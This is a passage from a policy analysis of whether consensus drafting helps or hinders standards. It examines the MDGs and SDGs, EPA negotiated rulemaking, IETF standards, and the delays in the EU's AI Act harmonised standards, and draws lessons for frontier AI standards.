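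Progress was much weaker in other areas. It was mixed on hunger, water and sanitation, and it did not systematically accelerate on the environment. In their 2017 version, McArthur and Rasmussen estimated that 99 million fewer people had access to improved drinking water than if the trends of the 1990s had continued.

None of this shows that the MDGs caused the improvements. McArthur and Rasmussen say they did not test for causation, and they disclose that McArthur had managed the UN project that advised on achieving the goals. They also discuss a 2013 study in which Friedman looked for the year when each trend turned and found a gain after 2000 only for debt relief. They object that this method can miss a lasting improvement that began a little early. That is a fair criticism, but an improvement that began before the goals is hard to credit to them.

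The SDGs look much worse. The UN has trend data for 139 of the 169 targets. According to the United Nations (2026), the world is on track or making moderate progress on 36% of these, is moving too slowly on 49%, and has fallen behind its 2015 starting point on 15%. The SDSN's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) projects that the world will achieve only 16% of targets by 2030. The Express Tribune's *Only 17% of SDGs on track* (2024) reports the UN's figure from two years earlier. That figure excludes targets with only moderate progress, so the difference between 17% and 36% doesn't show an improvement.

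The political effects seem to have been modest too. Fukuda-Parr cites a review of more than 3,000 studies, by over 70 academics, which found that the SDGs had mostly changed how people talk. Changes to institutions or policies had come mostly from local governments, small businesses and civil society groups, and seldom from national governments.

These results are hard to compare because the MDG figures measure acceleration, while the SDG figures measure distance from a target. Several SDG targets also require complete success. A country that cuts extreme poverty from 20% of its people to 8% has met a target to halve poverty, like the one in the MDGs, but is still failing a target to end it, like the one in the SDGs. A fairer comparison would apply McArthur and Rasmussen's method to the years since 2015. Even that would put the SDGs at a disadvantage, because they followed a decade of faster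 progress than the MDGs did, and progress that is already fast is harder to speed up.

### Does clearer wording help?

Critics of the SDGs often blame vague wording. For example, the target on income inequality does not say how fast inequality must fall. Its indicator compares income growth among the poorest 40% with the national average. If the poorest 40% gain 3% a year, the average is 2.5% and the very richest gain 6%, the country meets the target even though the gap between the richest and everyone else is widening. Fukuda-Parr says many governments and campaigners asked for a measure that would capture this gap, but the target's wording had already ruled one out.

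*Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress* (Green, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) examines whether better-worded targets see more progress. The researchers split the Aichi targets, 20 goals for protecting nature that governments adopted in 2010, into 54 elements. They invited 441 experts to score each element from 0 to 10 on qualities such as clarity and realism, and 49 took part. They then compared the scores with two official assessments of progress.

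Governments had made more progress on elements that the experts considered measurable, realistic and unambiguous. Each extra point for being unambiguous was associated with roughly three times the odds of a better progress rating. Elements that applied equally well at global and national level also tended to do better, though the evidence was weaker in one of the assessments. Ambition made no clear difference, but the study could hardly have detected one because the experts gave nearly all the elements similar scores for ambition.

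The result for realism is the strongest but also the least informative, because the experts gave their scores in January 2018, more than three years after the first progress assessment came out. Experts who knew that governments were meeting a target could hardly have called it unrealistic. Hindsight may have affected the other scores too, though probably less. Green and colleagues also tested each quality separately, although many of them were correlated, so it is unclear which one matters. Clear targets may simply concern easier subjects. A nature reserve, for example, is easier to define than sustainable farming, and probably easier to create.

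One of the targets avoids part of this problem. Governments were supposed to protect a set share of the world's land, choosing important places and managing them well. They were on track to meet the area requirement, but not the vaguer requirements about quality. All these requirements had the same drafters, deadline and general subject, so differences in procedure can't explain the gap. But governments had often met the area requirement by protecting remote, mountainous land that few people wanted to use. The clear number seems to have led them to act, but not to protect the places that mattered most.

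Vagueness has plausibly held back the SDGs, but the drafting procedure may still be to blame, because negotiators often agree on vague words when they can't agree on precise ones. "Leave no one behind", the slogan of the SDGs, could mean helping the poor or attacking inequality in general, and Fukuda-Parr thinks this is why it was so useful for building consensus. The drafting procedure could also explain the large number of targets, though Green and colleagues did not test whether long lists do worse than short ones.

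### Scope, money and the pandemic

The other explanations have less to do with who drafted the goals. The SDGs apply to every country and include problems that were getting worse, such as climate change. The MDGs also made little progress on the environment, although experts drafted them. If one set of goals includes more of the subjects on which both sets make little progress, its average result will be lower even if progress on each subject is the same.

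The MDG targets for child deaths and drinking water also had very different results, even though the same few people wrote them in the same style and with the same deadline. One difference is that health attracted money and new institutions. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria made its first grants in 2003, and a large American AIDS treatment programme began the same year. Experts disagree about which goals helped. *Lost in Transformation?* argues that the MDGs did most for neglected subjects such as sanitation and maternal health, and finds little sign that they mattered for AIDS, which was already prominent. McArthur and Rasmussen found large gains in AIDS treatment and only slight ones in sanitation.

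Funding conditions have been worse for the SDGs than they were for the MDGs. The United Nations (2026) lists falling aid and rising debt among the reasons for slow progress, along with wars, slower economic growth and climate change. However, the MDGs may have attracted some of their own funding. Aid shifted sharply towards health and other social services in those years, and a short list that donors had helped to write was convenient for them to support. Adjusting for spending would therefore remove part of whatever effect the MDGs had.

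The pandemic, which had nothing to do with how the SDGs were drafted, set back progress across the goals. But it can't fully explain the slow progress, since the Secretary-General was already warning in 2019 that the response needed to be much faster and more ambitious.

### What the open process achieved

Supporters of the SDGs can reasonably say that these figures don't measure what the open process was for. The MDGs included almost nothing on war or weak institutions, which Hearn and Strew regard as one reason the world left behind 1.4 billion people in countries affected by conflict. They cite a foundation's finding that campaigners helped secure the contentious goals on peace, inequality, climate change and consumption. Fukuda-Parr argues that under the usual UN procedure, governments would probably have started from the Panel's narrower draft. In the terms used for the invented Standards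 A and B, a list that omits a problem has a potential reduction of zero for that problem, however faithfully countries carry out the rest.

The second argument is about legitimacy. Poorer countries had good reason to resent the MDGs, which donors' officials had written for them. The SDGs gave every country obligations. Kenya's ambassador said he and his co-chair involved campaigners and companies so that these groups would help carry out the goals. Human rights groups largely ignored the MDGs at first, but sent full-time lobbyists to New York for the SDGs. *Lost in Transformation?* suggests that such groups will now press governments at home to keep the promises the groups fought for.

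Consultation might make governments more committed to the goals, as participation was supposed to do in the goal-setting experiments, but the evidence for this is again weak. Governments and companies took up the SDGs quickly, but the review of 3,000 studies suggests that they changed little of what they do. Taking part also doesn't bind a country's later leaders. The United States was among the 193 governments that adopted the goals, and the SDSN now lists it as an active opponent of them.

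Critics doubt that the process was very open. Esser points out that governments settled the final text in private, and that the UN published the public's ranking of issues without explaining why some were dropped. Reviews of each country's progress are voluntary, and Malone predicted in 2015 that governments would pick and choose among the goals.

Not all of the critics' predictions were accurate. Klasen repeated an estimate that the SDGs would need around 1,000 indicators, but the UN's second proposal had 159. The smaller set was easier to manage, but it left 48 targets without an indicator.

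The two procedures shared an important failing, in that neither put many numbers on rich countries' promises about aid and trade. The MDGs set numerical targets for poor countries but no real ones for rich countries, which is roughly what one would expect when donors' officials do the drafting. *Lost in Transformation?* finds that the corresponding SDG targets are rarely quantified either, even though developing countries took part in the negotiations and had demanded firmer commitments for decades. They were able to add subjects to the list, but could not impose obligations on governments that were free to refuse.

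### Learning from two cases

Two sets of goals are too few to separate the effect of who drafted them from the effects of everything else that changed. Scope, starting trends, funding and the pandemic all favour the MDGs, and any one of them might be enough to explain the gap. The comparison does not rule out that the SDGs would have done even worse if a few officials had written them, because governments might have ignored them. It also does not rule out that they would have done better with 30 targets.

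The episode is better evidence of what negotiators write than of what countries then do. Three groups drafted goals for the same purpose within 14 months of each other, and the group whose participants could each insist on their own items produced by far the longest list. The groups' remits differed somewhat, and this is only one episode, but people on both sides of the argument describe the bargaining similarly. The negotiation also finished on time despite its size, which is easier when drafters can settle disagreements by including everything. Including everything would have been harder if sponsors had needed to give something up for each new target, or if the drafters had agreed on a maximum number at the start.

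## What happened when other regulators and standards bodies drafted by consensus?

The UN's negotiators could often settle a disagreement by adding another target. Regulators can't do this as easily, because a power station can't obey two contradictory limits on the same pollutant. Since 1983, American agencies have negotiated rules with the companies and campaigners those rules affect, and researchers have measured how long the rules took and counted how many ended up in court.

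### How an American agency negotiates a rule

A US federal agency normally writes a proposed rule itself, invites comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. This is expert drafting with consultation. Negotiated rulemaking adds a stage of consensus drafting at the beginning. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, set out the procedure under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990:

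1. The head of the agency decides whether the subject is suitable. Among other things, they consider whether the rule will significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests, and whether representatives of those interests are likely to agree within a fixed period.
2. The agency publishes its plan and a list of proposed committee members. People who expect the rule to affect them significantly, and who think nobody on the list represents them, can apply for a seat.
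3. The committee, which normally has no more than 25 members and includes at least one from the agency, tries to agree on a text. Consensus means unanimity, unless the members unanimously choose a weaker test.
4. If they succeed, the agency usually publishes their text as its proposed rule, and the normal process of comments and possible lawsuits follows.

Each member can therefore block the committee's text but cannot stop the agency from writing its own rule. Members who would dislike the agency's rule have a reason to compromise.

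Consensus doesn't always weaken a rule, as a dispute about haze over the Grand Canyon shows. According to Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a nearby coal-fired power station cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days. The owners faced costs of about $2 billion, while environmental groups wanted a 90% cut averaged over three hours. After publishing its proposal, the EPA held two months of talks outside the formal procedure, and the two sides agreed on a 90% cut averaged over a full year. The environmental groups got a larger total reduction, and the owners could emit more in some weeks if they made up for it later.

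### Did negotiation save time?

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking mainly promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. A 1993 White House review claimed that negotiation had saved the EPA up to 18 months per rule. The claim rested partly on a comparison of four negotiated rules with the average for 150 of the agency's more substantial rules. Coglianese, then at Harvard, repeated the comparison with all the rules the EPA had negotiated by the end of 1996.

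| EPA rules | Mean days to finish | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| 150 substantial rules begun in the late 1980s | 1,108 | 872 |
| The four negotiated rules in the original study | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 finished negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| Those 12 and three unfinished ones, counted as ending in December 1996 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The saving of eleven months shrinks to about three when all the finished rules are included, and disappears when the unfinished ones are added. Coglianese also measured from a later starting point than the original study. He counted from the EPA's announcement that it would negotiate, whereas the original study used internal files that captured some of the preparation. For the four rules that both studies covered, his method gave a figure about four months shorter. Adding four months to the median for the 12 finished rules would make them slightly slower than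 ordinary rules.

Philip Harter, a lawyer whose 1982 work had turned negotiated rulemaking into a practical proposal, objected to how Coglianese measured the time it took. He argued that relying on published notices made the process look longer than it was, and cited cases in which an agency had proposed a rule before deciding to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he had ignored those earlier proposals and counted only from the decision to negotiate.

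Harter had a better point about a rule on leaks from chemical plants. The committee worked quickly, but Congress then changed the law, and the EPA made the agreement part of a much larger rule that took until 1994. Another rule, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took nearly seven years after one of the parties walked out. Without these two rules, the mean for the other ten is 781 days, which restores nearly all of the original saving. But new laws and bitter disputes delay ordinary rules too, so it would be unfair to exclude such cases from only one side of the comparison. A dozen rules are probably too few to show a saving or a loss of a few months.

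Elapsed time also understates the work involved in negotiation. Schuck and Kochevar cite a finding by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin that participants in negotiations used nearly twice as much of their available resources as participants in ordinary rulemaking. A committee has to keep meeting, while an agency's draft may go months without requiring much work from anyone.

### Did it prevent lawsuits?

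The same White House review claimed that negotiation had reduced the share of EPA rules challenged in court from 80% to 20%. Scholars, journalists and officials had repeated the 80% figure for years. Coglianese traced it to speeches by a former head of the EPA, and agency staff told him it was a rough estimate not based on systematic analysis. He checked court records and found that opponents had challenged about 26% of all EPA rules issued between 1987 and 1991. They had challenged 77 of the 220 significant rules (35%) issued under two major laws, on clean air and hazardous waste, and six of the 12 negotiated rules.

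The figures are fairly strong evidence against the claim that negotiation nearly eliminates lawsuits, and weak evidence that it makes them more common. If each negotiated rule had the ordinary 35% chance of a challenge, six or more of the 12 would end up in court about one time in five. If the true rate were the 20% that supporters claimed, the chance would be only about 2%.

The agency also chose which rules to negotiate, and it might have picked the most contentious ones. Coglianese thinks it probably picked less contentious ones, because the official criteria favour subjects on which agreement is likely. He also compared rules of similar importance. Opponents challenged three of the four major negotiated rules, compared with 57% of ordinary major rules, and three of the eight other negotiated rules, compared with 30% of other ordinary rules. The numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in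 them that negotiation would look better in a fairer comparison.

Harter and Coglianese also disagreed about which lawsuits should count. Harter told Congress that nobody had challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued as agreed. On this view, a lawsuit about something the agency changed or added isn't a failure of negotiation. Coglianese counted any challenge to a rule that came out of a negotiation. Harter's measure is better for judging whether participants keep their word, and Coglianese's for judging whether the agency avoids lawsuits. Coglianese also pointed out that Harter's claim was wrong, because outsiders had sued over terms that the participants accepted.

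One of these cases concerned coatings for wooden furniture. The committee included furniture makers, coating suppliers and environmental groups. The environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other dangerous chemicals, so the committee agreed on a list of chemicals "of potential concern" that the industry didn't use. The list put little burden on the furniture makers, but three chemical industry trade associations, none of which had a seat on the committee, challenged it in court.

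Participants also sued. An asbestos industry group signed a limited statement of agreement on asbestos in schools and then challenged the resulting rule. In talks on chemical leaks, an EPA official noticed that the industry's negotiators were overlooking a problem with compressors. They found it later and raised it in a lawsuit. Some of these challenges were mild, since a company may file before the deadline to keep its options open while it continues talking to the agency.

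The argument continued for years. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese rejected all of Harter's criticisms. Schuck and Kochevar, who are more sympathetic to negotiation, think Coglianese relied too heavily on one agency and a small sample. But they accept that nobody has thoroughly refuted him, and that Harter's objections mostly concern particular cases.

### Satisfied participants and absent ones

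Supporters also argued that negotiation produces better rules even if it doesn't save time. The main evidence comes from interviews. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) studied eight EPA negotiations, seven of which had succeeded, and 78% of the people they interviewed said the benefits of taking part exceeded the costs. But only six of the 101 interviewees came from the failed negotiation, and environmental groups were less satisfied than others.

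The two researchers then interviewed about 50 people who had taken part in ordinary EPA rulemaking. In an early draft, 76% of this group said the benefits had at least equalled the costs, compared with 85% of the negotiators. The draft found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued taking part. The final version, published in 2000, was more favourable to negotiation. Schuck and Kochevar report that the negotiators were significantly more satisfied with their rules, rated the scientific analysis more highly, and learned more from one another.

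The finding about learning fits the evidence from goal-setting experiments, in which participation helped most when people used it to work out how to do something. The finding about satisfaction is harder to interpret. Freeman and Langbein conclude that negotiation makes rules more legitimate, but they define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to the people who helped develop it. By that definition, the furniture rule could be highly legitimate because the companies that disliked it did not help develop it. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found that negotiated rules appeared more responsive than ordinary ones, but that their outcomes might be more unequal. She had expected negotiation to favour interests with more resources.

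Asking negotiators whether they were satisfied would not have revealed the problems with a rule on cleaner petrol. Car makers, oil companies, renewable fuel producers and environmental groups agreed on its outline, and the press praised the deal as a model. When the new petrol went on sale, some drivers complained of headaches and dizziness from an additive called MTBE. It later turned up in groundwater, and the people whose wells it polluted had not been represented in the negotiations. An agency working alone might have made the same mistake, because Congress had already required petrol with more oxygen, and MTBE was one way to supply it.

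Harter also claimed that negotiated rules tend to be stricter but cheaper to follow. Coglianese replied that Harter had no credible evidence for this. The interviews can't settle the question because they covered participants' opinions of the rules rather than the rules' effects.

The law professor William Funk had a deeper objection, that rules should follow from facts and reasoning, whereas negotiators can ignore the facts as long as everyone accepts the result. In a negotiation about wood-burning stoves, he says, the participants used scientific data as bargaining chips, and the EPA then presented the resulting deal as its own reasoned judgement. Schuck and Kochevar reply that interest groups bargain over ordinary rules too, but less openly, and that public comment and the courts can still catch a bad rule. This is a reasonable defence of negotiated regulations, but it wouldn't apply to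 a voluntary standard that no court reviews.

Agencies seem to have lost interest. Schuck and Kochevar combine their own count with an earlier one by Jeffrey Lubbers, another law professor. From 1991 to 1999, agencies created 63 negotiating committees, 40 of them voluntarily and the rest because Congress required it. From 2000 to 2007 they created 22, seven of them voluntarily. From December 2007 to April 2013 they announced 13 more, of which only two were voluntary. The high initial cost probably discouraged agencies, but a government body that promoted the procedure also closed in 1995, so the decline doesn't only reflect how well the procedure worked.

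### Why commercial stakes slow a committee down

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate over the internet. Anyone can take part, and its working groups adopt a text when they reach what they call rough consensus. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe examined why the IETF's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a big business.

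Simcoe measured how long documents took to get from first draft to publication, and used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was. Commercial groups might have had harder problems to solve, so he also compared documents that IETF groups published as standards with those they published only for information. If the technology had become more difficult, both kinds should have slowed down, whereas fights between companies over whose technology others would have to use should have delayed mainly the standards. He concluded that conflicts over who would gain from the standards helped to explain the slowdown.

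A hypothetical example shows how commercial stakes can delay consensus. Suppose two companies have built incompatible versions of the same feature. Engineers with no product at stake would accept either version on the first day. But each company would gain $10 million if the committee chose its version and nothing if it gave in, and each month of delay costs each company $500,000. A company that holds out for six months with an even chance of winning can expect to gain $5 million at a cost of $3 million, so both companies hold out. Together they spend $6 million competing for $10 million, while everyone else waits for a standard.

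The committee could end the deadlock by approving both versions, but then the two companies' products still wouldn't work together. Some delay is useful, because arguments can expose technical mistakes. Simcoe's study is better evidence about what slows committees down than about whether the slower standards were worse.

### Do open decisions protect the environment?

Research on environmental decisions has looked more directly at results. *Pathways to Implementation* (Jager, Newig and colleagues, 2020) used a case survey to study 305 decisions in Western democracies. In a case survey, researchers collect published accounts of decisions, such as a plan to clean up a river, and coders score each account on the same questions. These include how much power the participants had, how strongly the final decision protected the environment, and whether anyone carried it out.

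The researchers then used a statistical model to test several ways participation could help, such as by building agreement among participants or giving them knowledge and skills that help them carry out the decision. The results broadly favoured participation. They are more encouraging than the record of negotiated rulemaking, and they concern outcomes that matter more than lawsuits.

It is also easier to doubt, because a case survey reflects the choices of the people who wrote the cases. Suppose there are 50 participatory decisions and 50 ordinary ones, and 20 of each succeed. Scholars who favour participation write up 12 of the participatory successes but only six of the failures. They write up ordinary decisions without bias, covering four successes and six failures. A survey of the published cases would find a success rate of 67% for participatory decisions and 40% for ordinary ones,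 although the true rate is 40% for both.

Using several coders improves inter-rater reliability but doesn't remove this bias, since they all read the same accounts. An author who admired a process may have described both the discussions and the results too generously, which would create a correlation between the two. Officials may also choose participation where people already get on well. The negotiated rules have a similar selection problem, but Coglianese could at least count all of them, including those that went badly.

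### What carries over to AI

Drafting by consensus does not appear to save time. Negotiated rules took about as long as ordinary ones and required more work, and work on internet standards slowed as the commercial stakes rose. Negotiation seems to make a text more acceptable to the people who write it, but outsiders don't always accept it, and the writers' own support doesn't always last until the final version.

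The evidence conflicts most on stringency. Participation seems to go with stronger environmental decisions, and the Grand Canyon talks ended with a larger cut than the EPA had proposed. Yet the Mediterranean clean-up plan lost any real limit on dumping. The outcomes probably differed because of what would have happened without an agreement. The owners of the power station expected the EPA to impose an expensive rule if the talks failed, so they had a reason to make concessions. Governments around the Mediterranean could carry on dumping. If this is right, a consensus committee is more likely to write a demanding standard when somebody else is ready to write one if the committee can't agree.

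Frontier AI developers, like the companies in a negotiated rulemaking, are few and easy to identify, which is useful for negotiation. Schuck and Kochevar conclude that negotiation works best with a moderately sized group whose interests are clear and opposed. They contrast this with the negotiations Congress required over the No Child Left Behind Act, a law on school standards and testing. Parents, businesses, civil rights groups and many others had a stake, and several organisations sued over who was on the committee.

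AI is closer to the internet of the 1990s in its pace and commercial stakes. A developer that has already built its own safety tests would save money if a standard adopted them, so it would have a reason to hold out for this. Such conflicts are one possible cause of delay in the EU's AI standards. But companies that write a bad internet standard soon suffer for it because their own products fail to connect, while companies that write a weak AI safety standard might not suffer for years.

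The harm could instead fall on people who had no part in the drafting, as it did with MTBE. An agency can invite a furniture maker or a trucking association that it has overlooked, but it can't invite everyone a serious AI accident could affect, which is almost anyone. The companies that a frontier AI standard would bind therefore easily meet the law's test of a "limited number of identifiable interests", but the people it is meant to protect do not.

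## Why are the EU's consensus standards for AI late?

In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write technical standards supporting the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, by April 2025. The bodies approved the first standard in June 2026. The others were still unfinished that October, and by then the EU had postponed the duties they were meant to support. The people running the process partly blame consensus drafting, but the timetable was also very short and the subject was unusually hard.

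### From a request to a legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set general requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI inside medical devices. It requires these systems to be suitably accurate, for instance, and a standard can specify how to measure that. The European Commission described the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

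1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of Europe's three official standards bodies. It lists the legal requirements that the standards must cover and sets a deadline.
2. Experts in the bodies' working groups write a draft. Commission officials can attend and advise, but they don't vote or write the text.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the draft.
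4. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

The Commission therefore controls both ends of the process but not the middle. It can refuse a finished standard, but it can't rewrite one.

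### Two deadlines

The two bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical products), had already set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. By September 2025, people from organisations in more than 20 countries were taking part, including companies, researchers and consumer groups, according to slides the committee's secretariat presented to EU governments that month (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

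| Milestone | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Requested standards, first deadline | April 2025 | The bodies had approved none |
| Requested standards, revised deadline | August 2026 | They had approved one, in June 2026 |
| High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in the Act | August 2026 | The EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the revised deadline as August 2025. This is probably a mistake, because the Commission revised its request only in June 2025. Even the later date would have given companies no time to apply the standards before the duties began. The secretariat was already predicting that the first standards would arrive in the second half of 2026.

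The first deadline had been out of reach for some time. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials and scientific advisers reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how they fitted together. A committee can't usually fix such problems in two months.

The committee also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on managing AI. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a biased hiring tool that nobody is likely to sue over poses little risk to the organisation using it but may pose a serious risk to applicants' rights.

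### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC oversee JTC 21. On 30 September 2025 they stopped it from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. The committee had been spreading its effort across other work too. That month it had sent a draft on the skills professional AI ethicists need to public enquiry before any of the main standards the Commission was waiting for.

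Two weeks later the boards went further, adopting two exceptional measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Second, if the vote at the end of a public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

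The bodies wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and said they had a duty to balance speed against inclusiveness and consensus. They stressed that the measures were temporary and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. They had also consulted the four organisations the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups in standard-setting.

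The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that experts in the working groups had expressed concerns about the boards' decisions. The newsletter doesn't describe the concerns, but the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took them into account.

Normally, a national body that likes most of a draft can vote for it in the enquiry, ask for changes, and check at the formal vote that they were made. Under the October measure, a body that objects to one clause must either vote against the whole draft or accept the clause until the next version. If the Commission cites the standard in the meantime, companies can rely on the disputed clause to show they comply with the law.

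The small group also moved the last stage of drafting, for six drafts, from consensus towards expert drafting with consultation, since most working group members could now only comment. The national bodies could still reject the result in the enquiry vote.

### The first standard to arrive

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). The standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work so that its AI systems comply with the law. The draft that went to enquiry included sections on managing data, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents.

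The small drafting group was not responsible for the progress of EN 18286. The standard's working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the first day of the three-day meeting at which the boards asked for the small group. The draft then went through the ordinary public enquiry, which closed on 22 January 2026.

The approval probably didn't depend on skipping the formal vote either. A catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists its stage on 11 June 2026 as "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval". That status doesn't show who voted, and the approval announcement doesn't mention the procedure. But nearly five months passed between the end of the enquiry and the approval, and skipping the vote would presumably have saved some of that time. If the catalogue is right, the only AI Act standard the bodies had finished by October 2026 went through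 the full consensus procedure.

The Commission has since cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to the 2 December bulletin of the law firm Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Companies that follow the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. They will still have to show in other ways that they meet other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

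Progress on the other standards has been slow. In November 2025, the group working on risk management was still going clause by clause through requests to reconsider parts of its draft. The groups working on datasets and bias hoped to have working drafts by December. The cybersecurity draft was nearly ready for enquiry, and the committee had just approved new scopes for two standards on trustworthiness. According to European Parliament Research, all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development in October 2026.

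A year after the boards asked for the small group, none of its six drafts had become a published standard. This suggests that committee procedure was not the only thing delaying the drafts. It isn't evidence that small groups are slow, because the boards chose the drafts that were furthest behind.

These standards are for high-risk uses of AI, not for the most capable general-purpose models as such. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice instead.

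### How the delay moved the law

In May 2026, the Council and the Parliament adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate will apply from 2 August 2028. The law gives the delay in the standards as one reason for the postponement. Another problem was that some national arrangements for enforcing the Act were not in place.

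The delay in the standards has also postponed legal duties, so someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in early 2027 will have less protection than the original Act promised.

The postponement may also have weakened the incentive to agree. The EPA's readiness to impose its own rule seems to have encouraged agreement over the Grand Canyon. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission write "common specifications" when the standards are missing or inadequate, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were deficient.

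A company that disliked the high-risk duties therefore benefited more from the delay than it would have from prompt agreement. There is no public evidence that any company stalled for this reason. Many companies had good reason to want the standards early, because preparing for a general legal requirement is expensive without knowing what will satisfy it. But members of future committees have now seen that the EU may postpone a law when its standards are late.

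### Who is in the room?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities and 9% (about 13 people) from civil society. Asked about these figures, the European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that it had no official breakdown of the committee's more than 200 registered experts. It accepted that industry was in the majority, but argued that such technical standards need industry's knowledge.

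A year later, however, the Commission cited to the Ombudsman a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The committee's inclusiveness group had launched the questionnaire in March 2025.

The two counts may differ because the membership changed, some people did not answer, or consultants were classified differently. Suppose a committee has 40 company employees, 20 self-employed consultants and 40 people from universities, charities and public bodies. Industry has 60% of the members if the consultants count as industry, and 40% if they count as independents. Calling a consultant independent would be misleading if their client is a large AI company, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients.

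Numbers are also an imperfect guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. ETUC, the trade union confederation, leads the inclusiveness group, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS seems mostly to observe. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but this has to cover all their standards work, including toys and machinery as well as AI. A large technology company could easily assign more people to a single committee than either organisation could.

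Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the EU's highest court regards harmonised standards as part of EU law. The experts writing them would be making choices about fundamental rights as well as technical ones. Yet the public could not see the minutes of their meetings or a list of who they worked for.

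The Commission replied that drafts are not part of EU law until it cites the finished standard, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, arguing that this would exclude AI developers and the committee needs their expertise. That is a good argument against excluding people with interests, but the committee could keep them and still publish its members' names and employers.

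In April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it had done to include different groups. She was not satisfied about transparency and asked for a meeting on it. On 27 November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she asked the Commission to make sure that the bodies writing the AI standards work more openly. She can't force the Commission to do this.

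### Weighing the causes

The secretariat's slides list three difficulties: the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. The secretariat is well placed to know the causes, but it was explaining its own delay to the governments waiting for the standards. Its list leaves out the timetable, which is probably the most important cause.

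The Commission allowed 23 months for the first request, although it estimates that a European standard takes six years on average. The AI Act became final only in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline, so for more than a year the experts were writing standards for a law that could still change. EN 18286 missed the Commission's deadline but took about 37 months from request to approval, roughly half the average time. The comparison is rough, because the average covers many kinds of standards and JTC 21 had existed for two years before the request. Still, anyone who knew the average should have expected the committee to miss the April 2025 deadline.

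The novelty of the subject helps explain why some drafts are further behind than others. The working group that wrote EN 18286, the quality management standard, is also responsible for the risk management standard. It had the same leadership and consensus rules for both, but it agreed unanimously on EN 18286 while members were still disputing the risk standard. Quality management was already a familiar subject, and the EN 18286 draft includes tables matching its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, a general quality standard that companies in many industries already use. For the risk standard, experts had to decide how a company should assess threats to fundamental rights, which product safety standards had not explicitly covered before. Differences in procedure can't explain the gap between these two drafts, though they are only one pair.

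Consensus still seems to have added to the delay. Each request to reconsider a clause takes up meeting time, and a committee with members from more than 20 countries will receive many. The earlier evidence on negotiated rules and internet standards also gives no reason to expect consensus to be quick. But a small expert group would have faced the same unfinished law and hard questions about rights. It might have answered those questions sooner, perhaps by overlooking objections that the wider committee would have raised.

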